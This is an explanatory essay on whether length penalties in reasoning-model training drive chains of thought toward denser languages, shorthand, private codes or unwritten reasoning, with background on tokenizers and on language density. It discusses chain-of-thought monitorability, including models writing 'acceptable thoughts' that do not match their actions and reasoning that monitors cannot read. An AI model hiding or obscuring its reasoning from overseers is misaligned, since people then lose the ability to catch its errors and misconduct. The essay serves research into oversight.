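# Does training language models to reason efficiently push them toward denser languages or private codes?

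## How models reason in text and why its length is charged for

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Companies that sell these models charge by the length of the text the models produce, and some developers also penalize length during training. Some people argue that this pressure should push the reasoning toward human languages that say more per unit of text, toward abbreviations, and eventually toward codes that people cannot read. People who oversee AI systems read chains of thought to catch errors and misconduct, which they can do only if they understand the text.

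Reasoning in text began with prompting. Around 2022 researchers noticed that ordinary language models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt showed worked examples or told the model to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length, and a model can now write many thousands of words of reasoning on a hard problem.

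### Tokens and passes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a vocabulary that in current models often has 100,000 entries or more. The text is split into tokens by a tokenizer, a fixed procedure that developers settle before training. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging whichever neighbouring pair occurs most often in a large sample of text. In English, "t" and "h" merge early, then "th" and "e". Most common English words become single tokens, while a rare surname or the name of a chemical stays in several pieces. An English token averages about four characters. A sentence can take more tokens in a language that was rare in the sample because fewer of that language's character sequences were merged, not because of the language itself.

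To produce text, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. Each run is called a pass. In a pass, every token starts as a list of numbers and goes through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's numbers with information from earlier tokens, an operation called attention, and then transforms each token's numbers separately.

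Nothing moves back down the stack of layers, so the bottom layers can use an intermediate result from the top layer only if the model writes it down as a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities, therefore describes the written text as a working memory that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to go through at some point.

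Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, gives an example in a 2026 article. A user asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model tries 5 and 5, which have the right sum but a product of 25. It then tries 3 and 7 and checks both conditions again. The answer takes one line, but the false start and the checks take several. The model generated each token of those lines in a separate pass, and every later pass could use them.

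### What written steps add

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed that written steps help so much because they let the network do more operations in sequence, not just because they remind it of the right method. Nearly all leading models are transformers, the kind of layered network described above. In a single pass, the number of layers limits how many operations a transformer can do in sequence. With T written tokens, the limit rises to about T.

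Their proof shows how a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes some function, by writing one token per gate. For each gate, attention fetches the values of its two inputs from earlier in the text, a layer computes the output, and the model writes it down for later gates to use. So T tokens are enough for any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision cannot tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

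The experiments fit the theory. In one task, small transformers had to combine a series of reshufflings of five objects, which researchers believe cannot be done in parallel. Models that had to answer immediately mostly scored around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Models that wrote out each partial result solved the task. The extra instruction from the intermediate answers in their training data could have explained this, so Li and colleagues trained another group on the same answers without letting the models write them before responding. That group did not solve the task either. Adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7 can be done in parallel, and even shallow models managed it without writing out steps, at least on inputs of moderate length.

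How far a chain of thought could shrink depends on both the content and the number of its tokens. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, a model that wrote only a row of dots, as long as the reasoning would have been, did no better than one that answered immediately, so the tokens have to carry something. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed that a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little computational power, whereas one that grows in proportion to the input adds a good deal. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between writing 10 tokens and writing 1,000. Some problems therefore require a minimum chain length, whatever language the chain is in. But this result concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't give the minimum for an ordinary mathematics question, and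 a typical chain may be far longer than that minimum.

Neither result requires the tokens to be words. In the reshuffling task, the chain was just a list of symbols that the researchers had designed by hand, and it still worked.

Models are also becoming able to do more in one pass. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence for the link with prediction, which is usually measured by perplexity (lower is better). One architectural change is looping, which sends each token through the same layers more than once before the model writes anything.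 Raschka describes a small looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44. The depth is still fixed, and a long chain of thought adds far more sequential steps than one extra loop does. Even so, a newer model may write less simply because it needs fewer written steps.

### Training on answers that a program can check

A model first learns to predict a huge amount of mostly human text, which is why it reasons in readable language. Developers then apply reinforcement learning. In the version relevant here, the model attempts the same problem many times, and a program checks each final answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running the model's code against tests. Training then adjusts the network to make the attempts with higher reward more probable and the others less probable.

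The adjustment applies to the whole attempt, including the chain of thought. If a correct answer followed a page of muddled notes, the muddled notes become more likely too. According to Korbak and colleagues, this kind of reward shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to the answer, much as it shapes the numbers inside the network. The reward is the same whether the prose is clear or garbled, so long as the model can still use it. By default, the text stays readable because of a tendency left over from earlier training, which they call a natural language prior. They worry that this tendency could wear away as developers put more computation into reinforcement learning.

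Many AI developers are reluctant to reward models for readable reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, advises against training chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal, because a model might learn to write acceptable thoughts that no longer match its actions. OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed that it accidentally graded them in some runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects harder to measure.

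### The price of length

A model makes one pass through its network for each token it writes, so a reasoning chain of 10,000 tokens takes about ten times as many passes as a chain of 1,000. It takes somewhat more than ten times the computation, since each new token also attends to all the earlier ones. Companies that sell access to models bill by the token, and the bill usually includes reasoning that the customer never sees. Longer reasoning also takes more time, because the passes have to run one after another, and adding more chips does not remove that wait. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context), so longer reasoning leaves less room for the user's documents and the record of earlier work.

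A length penalty brings these costs into training by subtracting something from the reward for each token. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the penalty is 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens. The model makes four attempts at one problem:

| Attempt | Tokens | Answer | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | correct | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 6,000 | correct | 1 | 0.4 |
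| C | 1,000 | wrong | 0 | −0.1 |
| D | 5,000 | wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

A common training method compares each attempt with the average of its group. Without the length penalty, the average is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.5 above it and training encourages them equally. With the penalty, the average is 0.15. A now scores 0.65 above it and B only 0.25, so training favours whatever A did differently. The effect is strongest on problems the model already gets right every time. The plain reward is then the same for every attempt, so the model learns nothing from it, and attempts are ranked only by length.

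With the same numbers, an extra 3,000 tokens of checking lowers the reward by 0.3, so it raises the average reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. Below that, the model gets more reward on average by skipping the check, even if checking would make it more accurate. Korbak and colleagues mention that a length penalty could lead a model to cut out important steps of reasoning. Developers use gentler formulas, but all of them count tokens, and a token count can't be used to tell whether the model dropped a step or wrote it more briefly.

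Chains of thought can also get shorter without any change in how the model writes. Raschka compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. At similar performance, Luna uses 80% more tokens. He attributes this to the stronger model making fewer mistakes and backtracking less often. That explanation is plausible, so a falling token count is weak evidence of a denser language unless someone has also read the text.

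### Entropy

To say that one way of writing is denser than another requires a measure of information. The standard one is entropy, the average unpredictability of a symbol, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If the possible symbols have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, since heads and tails each have probability 1/2. If a coin is loaded to land heads nine times in ten, heads carries only 0.15 bits because it is so likely. Tails carries 3.32 bits but comes up only one time in ten. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss, so it takes about two tosses of the loaded coin to convey as much information as one toss of the fair coin.

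With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) tokens, a single token can carry at most 17 bits of information, and only if every token is equally likely at every point. Real text is far more predictable, so its tokens carry far less, which in principle leaves a lot of unused capacity. But entropy doesn't measure meaning. A string of tokens drawn uniformly at random reaches the full 17 bits per token and contains no reasoning. Some of the predictability in ordinary prose is also useful, because it lets a reader recover from a slip or a missing word.

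### Legibility, monitorability and faithfulness

Discussions of odd-looking reasoning tend to conflate legibility, monitorability and faithfulness. Legibility is how easily a person can understand the text of the chain of thought. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict from the chain what the model is doing. Faithfulness is how accurately the chain describes the computation that produced the answer.

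Here, "monitorability" means what an observer can tell from the chain of thought alone. The AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a primer from the British government body that tests advanced models, uses the word more broadly, for what an observer can tell from all the available evidence, including the system's actions.

A chain of thought can be legible, faithful or useful for monitoring without being all three. A chain in Korean is illegible to someone who reads only English, but a monitor that knows Korean may be able to follow it. A chain in flawless English is legible but unfaithful if it leaves out the consideration that decided the answer. An incomplete chain can still be good enough for monitoring if it mentions what the observer is looking for, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

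Each property also needs its own test. For legibility, Korbak and colleagues suggest asking another language model to rate a chain for clarity and coherence. For faithfulness, a researcher can alter the chain and see whether the answer changes; if it rarely does, the answer probably did not depend much on the written steps. To test monitorability directly, a researcher can give a monitor the chains of models that sometimes misbehave and count how many cases it catches. The result depends partly on how hard the tasks are. On a hard enough task, the model has to write its reasoning down because it cannot reach the answer in one pass. On an easier task, it writes its reasoning only because it tends to, and Korbak and colleagues list a length penalty among the things that could remove that tendency.

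## The argument that a price on length favours denser reasoning

If every token lowers the reward, a model can earn more by fitting the same reasoning into fewer tokens. Set out as four premises and a conclusion, the argument that this will change the language of reasoning is:

1. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and on how many tokens the model writes.
2. Nothing in the reward depends on whether a person can read the chain of thought.
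3. Some ways of writing carry the same reasoning in fewer tokens than ordinary prose.
4. Reinforcement learning can find one of them.
5. Therefore models trained this way will move toward denser writing, and may end up with a code that people cannot read.

Much of the material for this argument comes from Korbak and colleagues, who also cite earlier experiments in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English. They do not claim that the drift would be toward denser codes. That claim comes mostly from posts on AI safety forums, whose writers point out that words like "the" and "is" use a token each and seem to add little. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, lists a new and more efficient language as one of six possible causes of strange reasoning text. The other five, which include useless habits and gradual drift, can produce strange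 text without saving any tokens, so strangeness alone is not evidence for the argument.

### When a denser language pays

Suppose a task requires the model to write down $I$ bits of information, and its language carries $d$ bits per token. The length of the chain is then

$$L = \frac{I}{d}$$

Suppose also that a correct answer earns 1 and each token costs $\lambda$. Moving from a language with density $d_1$ to a denser one with density $d_2$ raises the average reward only if

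$$\lambda I\left(\frac{1}{d_1} - \frac{1}{d_2}\right) > \Delta p$$

where $\Delta p$ is the resulting fall in the probability of a correct answer.

A hypothetical task that needs 6,000 bits takes 2,000 tokens at 3 bits per token and 1,500 at 4 bits per token. With a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, using 500 fewer tokens reduces the penalty by 0.01, so the denser language increases the total reward if it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. With a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier example of four attempts at one problem, the same saving offsets a loss of five percentage points.

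The savings shrink as the language gets denser. Going from 4 to 5 bits per token saves 300 tokens, and going from 5 to 6 saves 200. Even a code that used all 17 bits available from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would need about 353 tokens for this task. At the lower penalty, going from 3 bits to 17 is worth about 3.3 percentage points, and more than half of that gain comes from going from 3 to 6. This favours modest abbreviation over the densest possible code, unless the penalty is large.

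A model can also shorten the chain by lowering $I$. If it leaves out a quarter of what it would otherwise have written and keeps the same language, it saves the same 500 tokens. The four premises don't account for this option, which is probably easier whenever the chain contains repetition or needless checks.

In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) collected figures that can go into the formula. They gave several models 31 different instructions about how to write their reasoning. The table shows some results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on 500 mathematics questions. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the penalty above which each style would earn more than the default instruction to think step by step.

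| Instruction | Average tokens | Accuracy | Break-even penalty per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% | – |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% | 0.06 |
| Use only numbers or equations | 222 | 79% | 0.05 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% | 0.05 |
| Use only bullet points | 185 | 75% | 0.15 |
| Respond in Chinese | 326 | 75% | 0.23 |

With 500 questions, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance, so the break-even figures are rough. The instructions also changed how much the model wrote down, not just how densely it wrote. Lee and colleagues found that almost all the styles fell on a single curve of accuracy against token count. Most questions seemed to need a minimum number of tokens for a correct answer, whatever the style. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right whenever it used more than about 53 tokens and wrong whenever it used fewer, with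 two exceptions among the 31 instructions. If ungrammatical English expressed the same reasoning in fewer tokens, its accuracy should have been above the curve. This is evidence against the premise that models can readily write more densely without losing accuracy, but the models were following an unfamiliar instruction, and a model trained in a terse style might do better.

### How much room a token has

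The forum post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* discusses whether models will stop reasoning in text. One argument it lists is that text loses a lot of information, since vocabulary size limits each token to about 17 bits.

Ordinary reasoning text is far below that ceiling. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculated the entropy of the model's prediction at each of more than a million tokens as Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, worked on competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672, which is about 1 bit if they used natural logarithms, as most such software does. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the most predictable 60% of tokens add almost nothing to the total entropy.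 The 3 bits per token in the invented example is therefore probably an overestimate.

Some of the gap comes from text the model needs. Suppose a chain contains the line "47 × 86 = 4,042". The model may be nearly certain of each digit of the result as it writes it, so the digits have almost no entropy, but later steps still need the number. In Shannon's sense, a calculation adds no information, because the question already determines the result. So the $I$ in the formula has to be something like the quantity of intermediate results the model must keep, rather than the entropy of the chain. There is no standard way to measure that quantity. The formula is useful for seeing how the price, density and accuracy trade off, but we can't work out from measured entropy how far a real chain could shrink.

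The accuracy lost to compression, $\Delta p$, also depends on which tokens are compressed. Wang and colleagues found that the least predictable tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions. The most predictable were often word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. An abbreviated style could drop some of these without loss, but not the digits of a result. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to replace stretches of their reasoning with compact lists of numbers that are not text. When they compressed arbitrary stretches, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 54.7% to 17.3%, but it fell only to 51.8% when they left the numerical tokens as text.

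### A denser code that works

In *Thinking Without Words*, IBM researchers Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained a model to reason in a code much shorter than prose. They added 64 new tokens with no initial meaning to the model's vocabulary and limited its reasoning to a sequence of at most 128 of these tokens. In the first phase of training, the model could see an ordinary written chain of reasoning while producing the code, but only the question and the code while producing the answer. Anything useful in the written chain therefore had to pass through the code. The researchers then trained the model to produce the code from the question alone, repeated both phases, and finished with reinforcement learning.

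On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% when reasoning in the code, using an average of 144 tokens including the answer. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. By the formula, the code would get a higher reward than words at any penalty above about 0.012 per 1,000 tokens, a far lower threshold than for any style in the table. Shuffling the code tokens cut accuracy by almost eight points, so the model was using their order and not just their number.

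The premise that denser encodings exist is therefore true for problems like these, but the result is less impressive than an elevenfold saving suggests. A version trained to answer without any chain of thought already scored 85.8%, so many of the problems needed little written reasoning. On the harder AIME 2025 competition problems, the average length fell only from 9,343 tokens to 3,438. The code was capped at 128 tokens, so most of the remaining tokens were presumably ordinary text in the answer, where the model could still reason in words.

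### Tokens as computation

The formula treats a token purely as a container for information. But each token also gives the model another pass through its network, so a denser language leaves fewer passes in which to compute. If a task needs at least $S$ passes in sequence, a better estimate of the minimum length is

$$L = \max\left(\frac{I}{d},\, S\right)$$

Once the chain is down to $S$ tokens, greater density can't shorten it further. If the invented task needed 1,800 passes, moving from 3 to 4 bits per token would save 200 tokens instead of 500. At the lower penalty, that saving is worth 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, so even a small loss of accuracy would outweigh it.

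For some tasks, the minimum chain length provably grows with the size of the problem. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, studied an idealized model that, for each new token, can use only a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and a fixed number of individual tokens from it. One of their tasks is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones. They showed that if the chain is too short, some pairs of strings with different answers give the model identical information at every step, so it writes the same chain for both and gets one wrong. The chain must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. They proved the same for finding whether a path connects two points in a network, and for a task that involves matching three numbers.

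These proofs cover every encoding, readable or not, as long as the vocabulary grows no faster than the task's set of symbols. With an unlimited vocabulary, one token could hold the running count of ones for a string of any length. A real tokenizer's vocabulary is fixed, so a denser language can shorten the chain on such tasks by some constant factor, but doubling the input still roughly doubles the minimum chain length. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) contains similar results for a different idealized transformer.

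Shortening reasoning chains by a constant factor can still save a lot of money. Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's chains grew about linearly on these tasks and that Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Performance dropped sharply when they set the token budget too low. But the models often used many more tokens than the proofs require, so their chains could be compressed before reaching the computational limit.

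The need for computation also doesn't keep the chain readable. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) compares a transformer with the best that any shallow computation could do on the same task. If a chain raises accuracy above that ceiling, it must contain tokens that build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input. So the objection weakens the prediction that chains will become extremely short, but a long chain in a private code would satisfy these theorems just as well as one in English.

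### Whether training would find a code

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model sometimes writes. Suppose a terse style appears once in 1,000 attempts and training makes 16 attempts at each problem. The style then appears on about one problem in 63, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. A code that depends on twenty unusual word choices, each with a one-in-ten chance, has a probability of $10^{-20}$ per attempt and will in practice never appear. It could only develop through small steps that each increase the reward.

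Dropping "the" from a sentence saves a token immediately, and the rest of the sentence still makes sense. Giving a familiar word a new meaning is harder, because the model gains nothing until it both writes the word in the new sense and uses it in that sense on later passes. 1a3orn describes gradual ways this could still happen. A few words might first acquire slightly unusual meanings and then shift further, or a model might alternate between two languages more and more often until they merge.

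Direct attempts to produce a private code through reinforcement learning have mostly failed. When Ramji and colleagues skipped the preparatory training and used only reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored 82.0% on MATH-500, about the same as the original model's 82.4%. The test was hard because the new tokens started as random numbers, whereas the model had already learned ordinary words. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports that reinforcement learning had not found reasoning that was both unreadable and helpful after about 4,000 steps, though the model was very small.

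Training also tends to keep a model close to where it began. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on fixed examples. Reinforcement learning tended to find the solutions to a new task that were closest to the original model, measured by how much the probabilities of its outputs had changed. Wang and colleagues found compatible evidence in a 14-billion-parameter model. Of the 20% of positions where the next token was least predictable, about 87% were the same before and after training. Readable language could therefore survive without being rewarded. A penalty on length weakens this argument, because the closest solution that is both correct and short may be further from ordinary prose than the closest correct solution of any length.

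Training does sometimes reward human-like text. GRPO, a widely used training method, includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which was trained on human language. Some developers remove this penalty, as Xie and colleagues did to save computation. Korbak and colleagues describe a less direct influence: if training rewards final answers for looking good to people, the chain may change too, because the same network writes both. These influences make it hard to know what a legible chain is evidence of. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one commenter argues that Anthropic's models reason in readable English because of pressure on their chains, so they can't show what happens by default.

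A model must also be able to reason in the new code. *All Code, No Thought* reports that accuracy can drop significantly when models reason in ciphered text. That loss is part of $\Delta p$, and at the small penalties in the examples above it would outweigh almost any saving from shorter reasoning. Natural language starts with a large advantage. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* calls it a possible "strong local optimum", partly because models learn from text in which reasoning is written out in natural language. A model must also produce readable essays, emails and code for its users, so if it reasoned in unfamiliar concepts, it would have to translate them.

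The premise that training can find a denser encoding is therefore plausible for styles close to ordinary prose but doubtful for an invented language. More computation, larger models or a long series of training runs could change that.

### Four outcomes

"Denser reasoning" can mean a switch to another human language, shorthand, a private code, or reasoning that the model does not write down. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a proposed classification, groups compressed sentences, mixed languages, invented languages and jargon under "linguistic drift". It recommends against calling these "neuralese", a common name for long reasoning outside text. The distinction matters because these outcomes leave different evidence. If a length penalty causes any of them, the effect should grow with the penalty and weaken or vanish without one.

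If a model changes to another human language to save tokens, the model's own tokenizer should encode the same content in fewer tokens in that language, however compact the language looks or sounds. The model should use whichever language needs the fewest tokens among those it reasons in well, even when the user wrote in another. A translation of its reasoning should contain all the steps, so a reader who relies on one should lose little. Language mixing that saves no tokens, or that appears in training without a length penalty, needs another explanation.

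Shorthand should drop the most predictable words first, such as articles and connecting words, and a reader who knows the subject should be able to put them back. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports a case that fits, in which Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained alternately for accuracy and for brevity. During the brevity phase, the model adopted a "telegraphic" style with phrases such as "cosine even, sine odd", and it largely returned to full sentences when accuracy training resumed. The style came and went with the pressure for brevity, which is good evidence that the pressure caused it. The word "but" also became rarer and then recovered along with length, so the model was probably reconsidering its steps less often as well as abbreviating them. 1a3orn has also examined shorthand in released models, but it is harder to interpret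 because outsiders can't switch the pressure on and off.

A private code should also save tokens, but a knowledgeable reader could not restore its meaning by filling in missing words. 1a3orn suggests two further tests. The new vocabulary should have the frequency pattern of human languages, in which a few words are very common and most are rare, and removing the new terms should hurt performance badly. If the terms are useless habits, removing them should do little harm. The removal test is more informative, since many things besides languages follow such frequency patterns. The 64 tokens that Ramji and colleagues introduced developed such a pattern during training.

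Real examples may not fit a single category. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of its Claude Mythos 5 model as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. In a few training environments with long tasks, the company also saw invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, though the model usually returned to normal language just before replying or using a tool. The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reprints an extract, apparently from a game of solitaire, and tentatively calls it compression. That description fits the card moves, which appear as short strings of symbols that a player could probably work out, but not the rows of skull emojis or the long scream spelled out in capitals, which use up tokens without any obvious benefit.

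When a model leaves some of its reasoning unwritten, the chain gets shorter but not denser. In the formula, $I$ falls and $d$ doesn't change. The remaining text may be ordinary English, but with steps missing that a reader can't reconstruct from it. The model might do those steps within a single pass, or an altered architecture might carry them forward as numbers, which is called latent reasoning. If the answers stay correct, and deleting or changing the remaining text rarely affects them, the model is probably doing the reasoning outside the text. Unwritten reasoning is worse for oversight than a private code of the same length, because an investigator can at least collect samples of a code and try to decipher them.

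## How much information human languages carry per syllable, character and token

The simplest way for a model to make its reasoning denser would be to switch to a human language that carries more information per token. But claims that one language is denser than another are usually based on counts of syllables or written characters, which don't convert directly into tokens. Most current tokenizers use more tokens for a Chinese text than for the same text in English, even though the Chinese version has fewer characters.

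### Syllables and the speed of speech

Some languages sound fast to outsiders, and linguists have asked whether the speed makes up for syllables that carry little information. *A cross-language perspective on speech information rate* (Pellegrino, Coupé and Marsico, 2011) compared seven languages, measuring density by how many syllables each needed for the same texts, relative to Vietnamese. A language that needs 200 syllables for a text that takes 100 in Vietnamese has a density of 0.5. People spoke the denser languages more slowly, but the languages did not necessarily convey information at the same overall rate.

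*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to 17 languages from nine families in Europe and Asia. The researchers recorded 170 native speakers reading 15 short texts with the same meaning in every language, about 240,000 syllables in all. They calculated speech rate by dividing the number of syllables by the reading time, excluding pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. They counted syllables by dictionary pronunciation, so "probably" had three even when a speaker dropped one.

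They estimated information per syllable separately, from large collections of written text. For each language they calculated

$$ID = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

where $y$ is a syllable and $x$ is the syllable before it in the same word, or a marker if $y$ begins the word. This is the entropy of a syllable for someone who already knows the previous one. It ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research agency, compares 5 bits to guessing among 32 possible syllables and 8 bits to guessing among 256.

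Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gives the information rate, which averaged 39.15 bits per second. At that rate, a Basque speaker would say about 8.2 syllables a second and a Vietnamese speaker about 4.9. Speakers varied around this average, with a standard deviation of 5.1 bits per second (13%). The equivalent figure for syllables per second was 17%, so languages are more alike in information rate than in speed.

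The absolute figure also depends on the method. Some of the written sources gave only word frequencies, so Coupé and colleagues had to ignore everything before the current word. A listener who knows the sentence and the topic can predict much more, so the true information per syllable is lower. The comparison between languages is more reliable, because the entropy estimates correlated at 0.91 with an older measure that counts the syllables each language uses for the same content.

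A dense language saves speakers little time, because they say information-rich syllables more slowly. A model uses about the same compute for each token, however much information the token carries. Vietnamese needs 40% fewer syllables than Basque to convey the same number of bits, so if each syllable were one token, a model would need 40% fewer tokens in Vietnamese. The speech studies therefore give no reason to expect a message to take the same compute in every language, but they don't show which languages would take the least, because tokens aren't syllables.

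Coupé and colleagues suggest that people avoid languages that are both dense and fast because such speech is hard to plan, pronounce and follow. A language both sparse and slow would lengthen each turn in a conversation and strain working memory. A model reasoning to itself has no listener who must keep up. However, a standard transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, so it can't spend longer on a token that carries more information, as a speaker can with a syllable.

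### Dense languages and conversation

*Human Languages with Greater Information Density Increase Communication Speed* (Aceves and Evans, 2021; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024) covered far more languages with a cruder measure. Aceves and Evans collected translations of the same texts, including Bibles, film subtitles and European Union documents, in 998 languages. They then replaced each word with a Huffman code, a string of zeros and ones that is short for common words and long for rare ones. If a text used only four words, with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, their codes would have 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits. The average would be 1.75 digits per word, compared with 2 if every code had the same length. A language counted as denser if its coded translation had fewer digits.

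Aceves and Evans compared this density with the length of a recorded Bible in 265 languages and found that denser languages had shorter recordings. They present this as a contrast with earlier work, which found that people speak dense languages slowly. Both findings can be true, because the earlier work measured bits per syllable, while Aceves and Evans measured bits for a whole text. If people speak at a roughly fixed number of bits per second, a text that needs fewer bits should take less time. Each language had only one recording, so the recordings are weak evidence about any single language.

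Aceves and Evans also analysed more than 5,800 conversations in 14 languages. They placed each word in a space where words with similar uses lie close together, and measured how far a conversation's words lay from their centre. Conversations in denser languages covered a narrower range and stayed closer to their opening topic. Wikipedia articles in 140 languages showed the same pattern. The study is observational, and Aceves and Evans say it can't establish that denser languages cause this narrowness. If they do, a model reasoning in a dense language might consider fewer possibilities.

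The density measure can be interpreted more simply as reflecting how many words a text uses. In *Information density as a predictor of communication dynamics*, Lupyan, Contreras Kallens and Dale point out that the two correlate above 0.9. A language can use fewer words just by attaching to its nouns and verbs what English writes as separate words. Aceves and Evans got similar results when they coded single characters instead of words, so spacing alone doesn't explain their findings. Lupyan and colleagues also found that a language's population and vocabulary size were closely related to density, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of density.

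### Characters and bytes

The differences between languages appear largest in writing. Google's *Which languages convey the most information in the least space* (2016) gives the example of "I don't eat meat", which takes 16 characters in English, including spaces, and four in Chinese. A Chinese character usually stands for a whole unit of meaning, while an English letter is only part of one. Based on character frequencies alone, a Chinese character has an entropy of about 9.6 bits and an English letter about 4.

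Much of the advantage disappears when a computer stores the text. Under UTF-8, the standard way to encode text, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a common Chinese character takes three, so the sentence about meat takes 16 bytes in English and 12 in Chinese. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) describes the same trade-off between more bytes per character and fewer characters. Compression narrows the gap further because it removes what is predictable in each language. *Information content of text in English and Chinese* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, concludes from several such exercises that the languages differ little. Which one took less space depended on the texts, the direction of translation and the compression method.

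Languages differ consistently in how predictable their writing is. Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer (2023), in *A large quantitative analysis of written language*, trained a language model on more than 6,500 documents in 2,069 languages and estimated the entropy of each. A language that was harder to predict than another in one collection of texts tended to be harder in other collections too. This is compatible with the compression results, because a language with more entropy per symbol may use fewer symbols, so the total for a given message stays about the same.

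### From characters to tokens

Whether Chinese stays compact when measured in tokens depends on the sample of text used to build the tokenizer. Many tokenizers start from bytes, and each common Chinese character is three bytes, so the four-character sentence is 12 tokens before any merging. If the sample contained plenty of Chinese, the bytes of each common character merge into one token and frequent pairs of characters then merge into words, so the sentence takes four tokens or fewer. If the sample was mostly English, those merges come late or never, and the sentence may stay close to 12 tokens. The English version takes about five, since nearly all its pieces are common.

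*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compares Tekken, the tokenizer of the French company Mistral, with a tokenizer of the same vocabulary size (131,072) that Serval built from French, English and computer code. On 123 English news articles and their Chinese translations, Serval's tokenizer used 51,452 tokens for English and 155,652 for Chinese, about three times as many. Tekken used 53,975 and 75,374, a ratio of 1.4. The Chinese text was the same both times, so its density per character can't explain the difference between the two ratios.

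In another experiment, Serval kept the vocabulary and amount of training text fixed and changed only the share of French. With no French in the sample, a French text took about 1.8 times as many tokens as its English equivalent. With a quarter French, the ratio fell to 1.17. With the largest share of French, it was about 0.74, so the French text took fewer tokens than the English.

Older tokenizers used more tokens for most other languages than for English. Larger vocabularies can narrow this gap. GPT-2's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens in 2019, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), and GPT-4o's had about 200,000 in 2024. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that a Hindi text takes 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, which has about 100,000 entries, and 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's.

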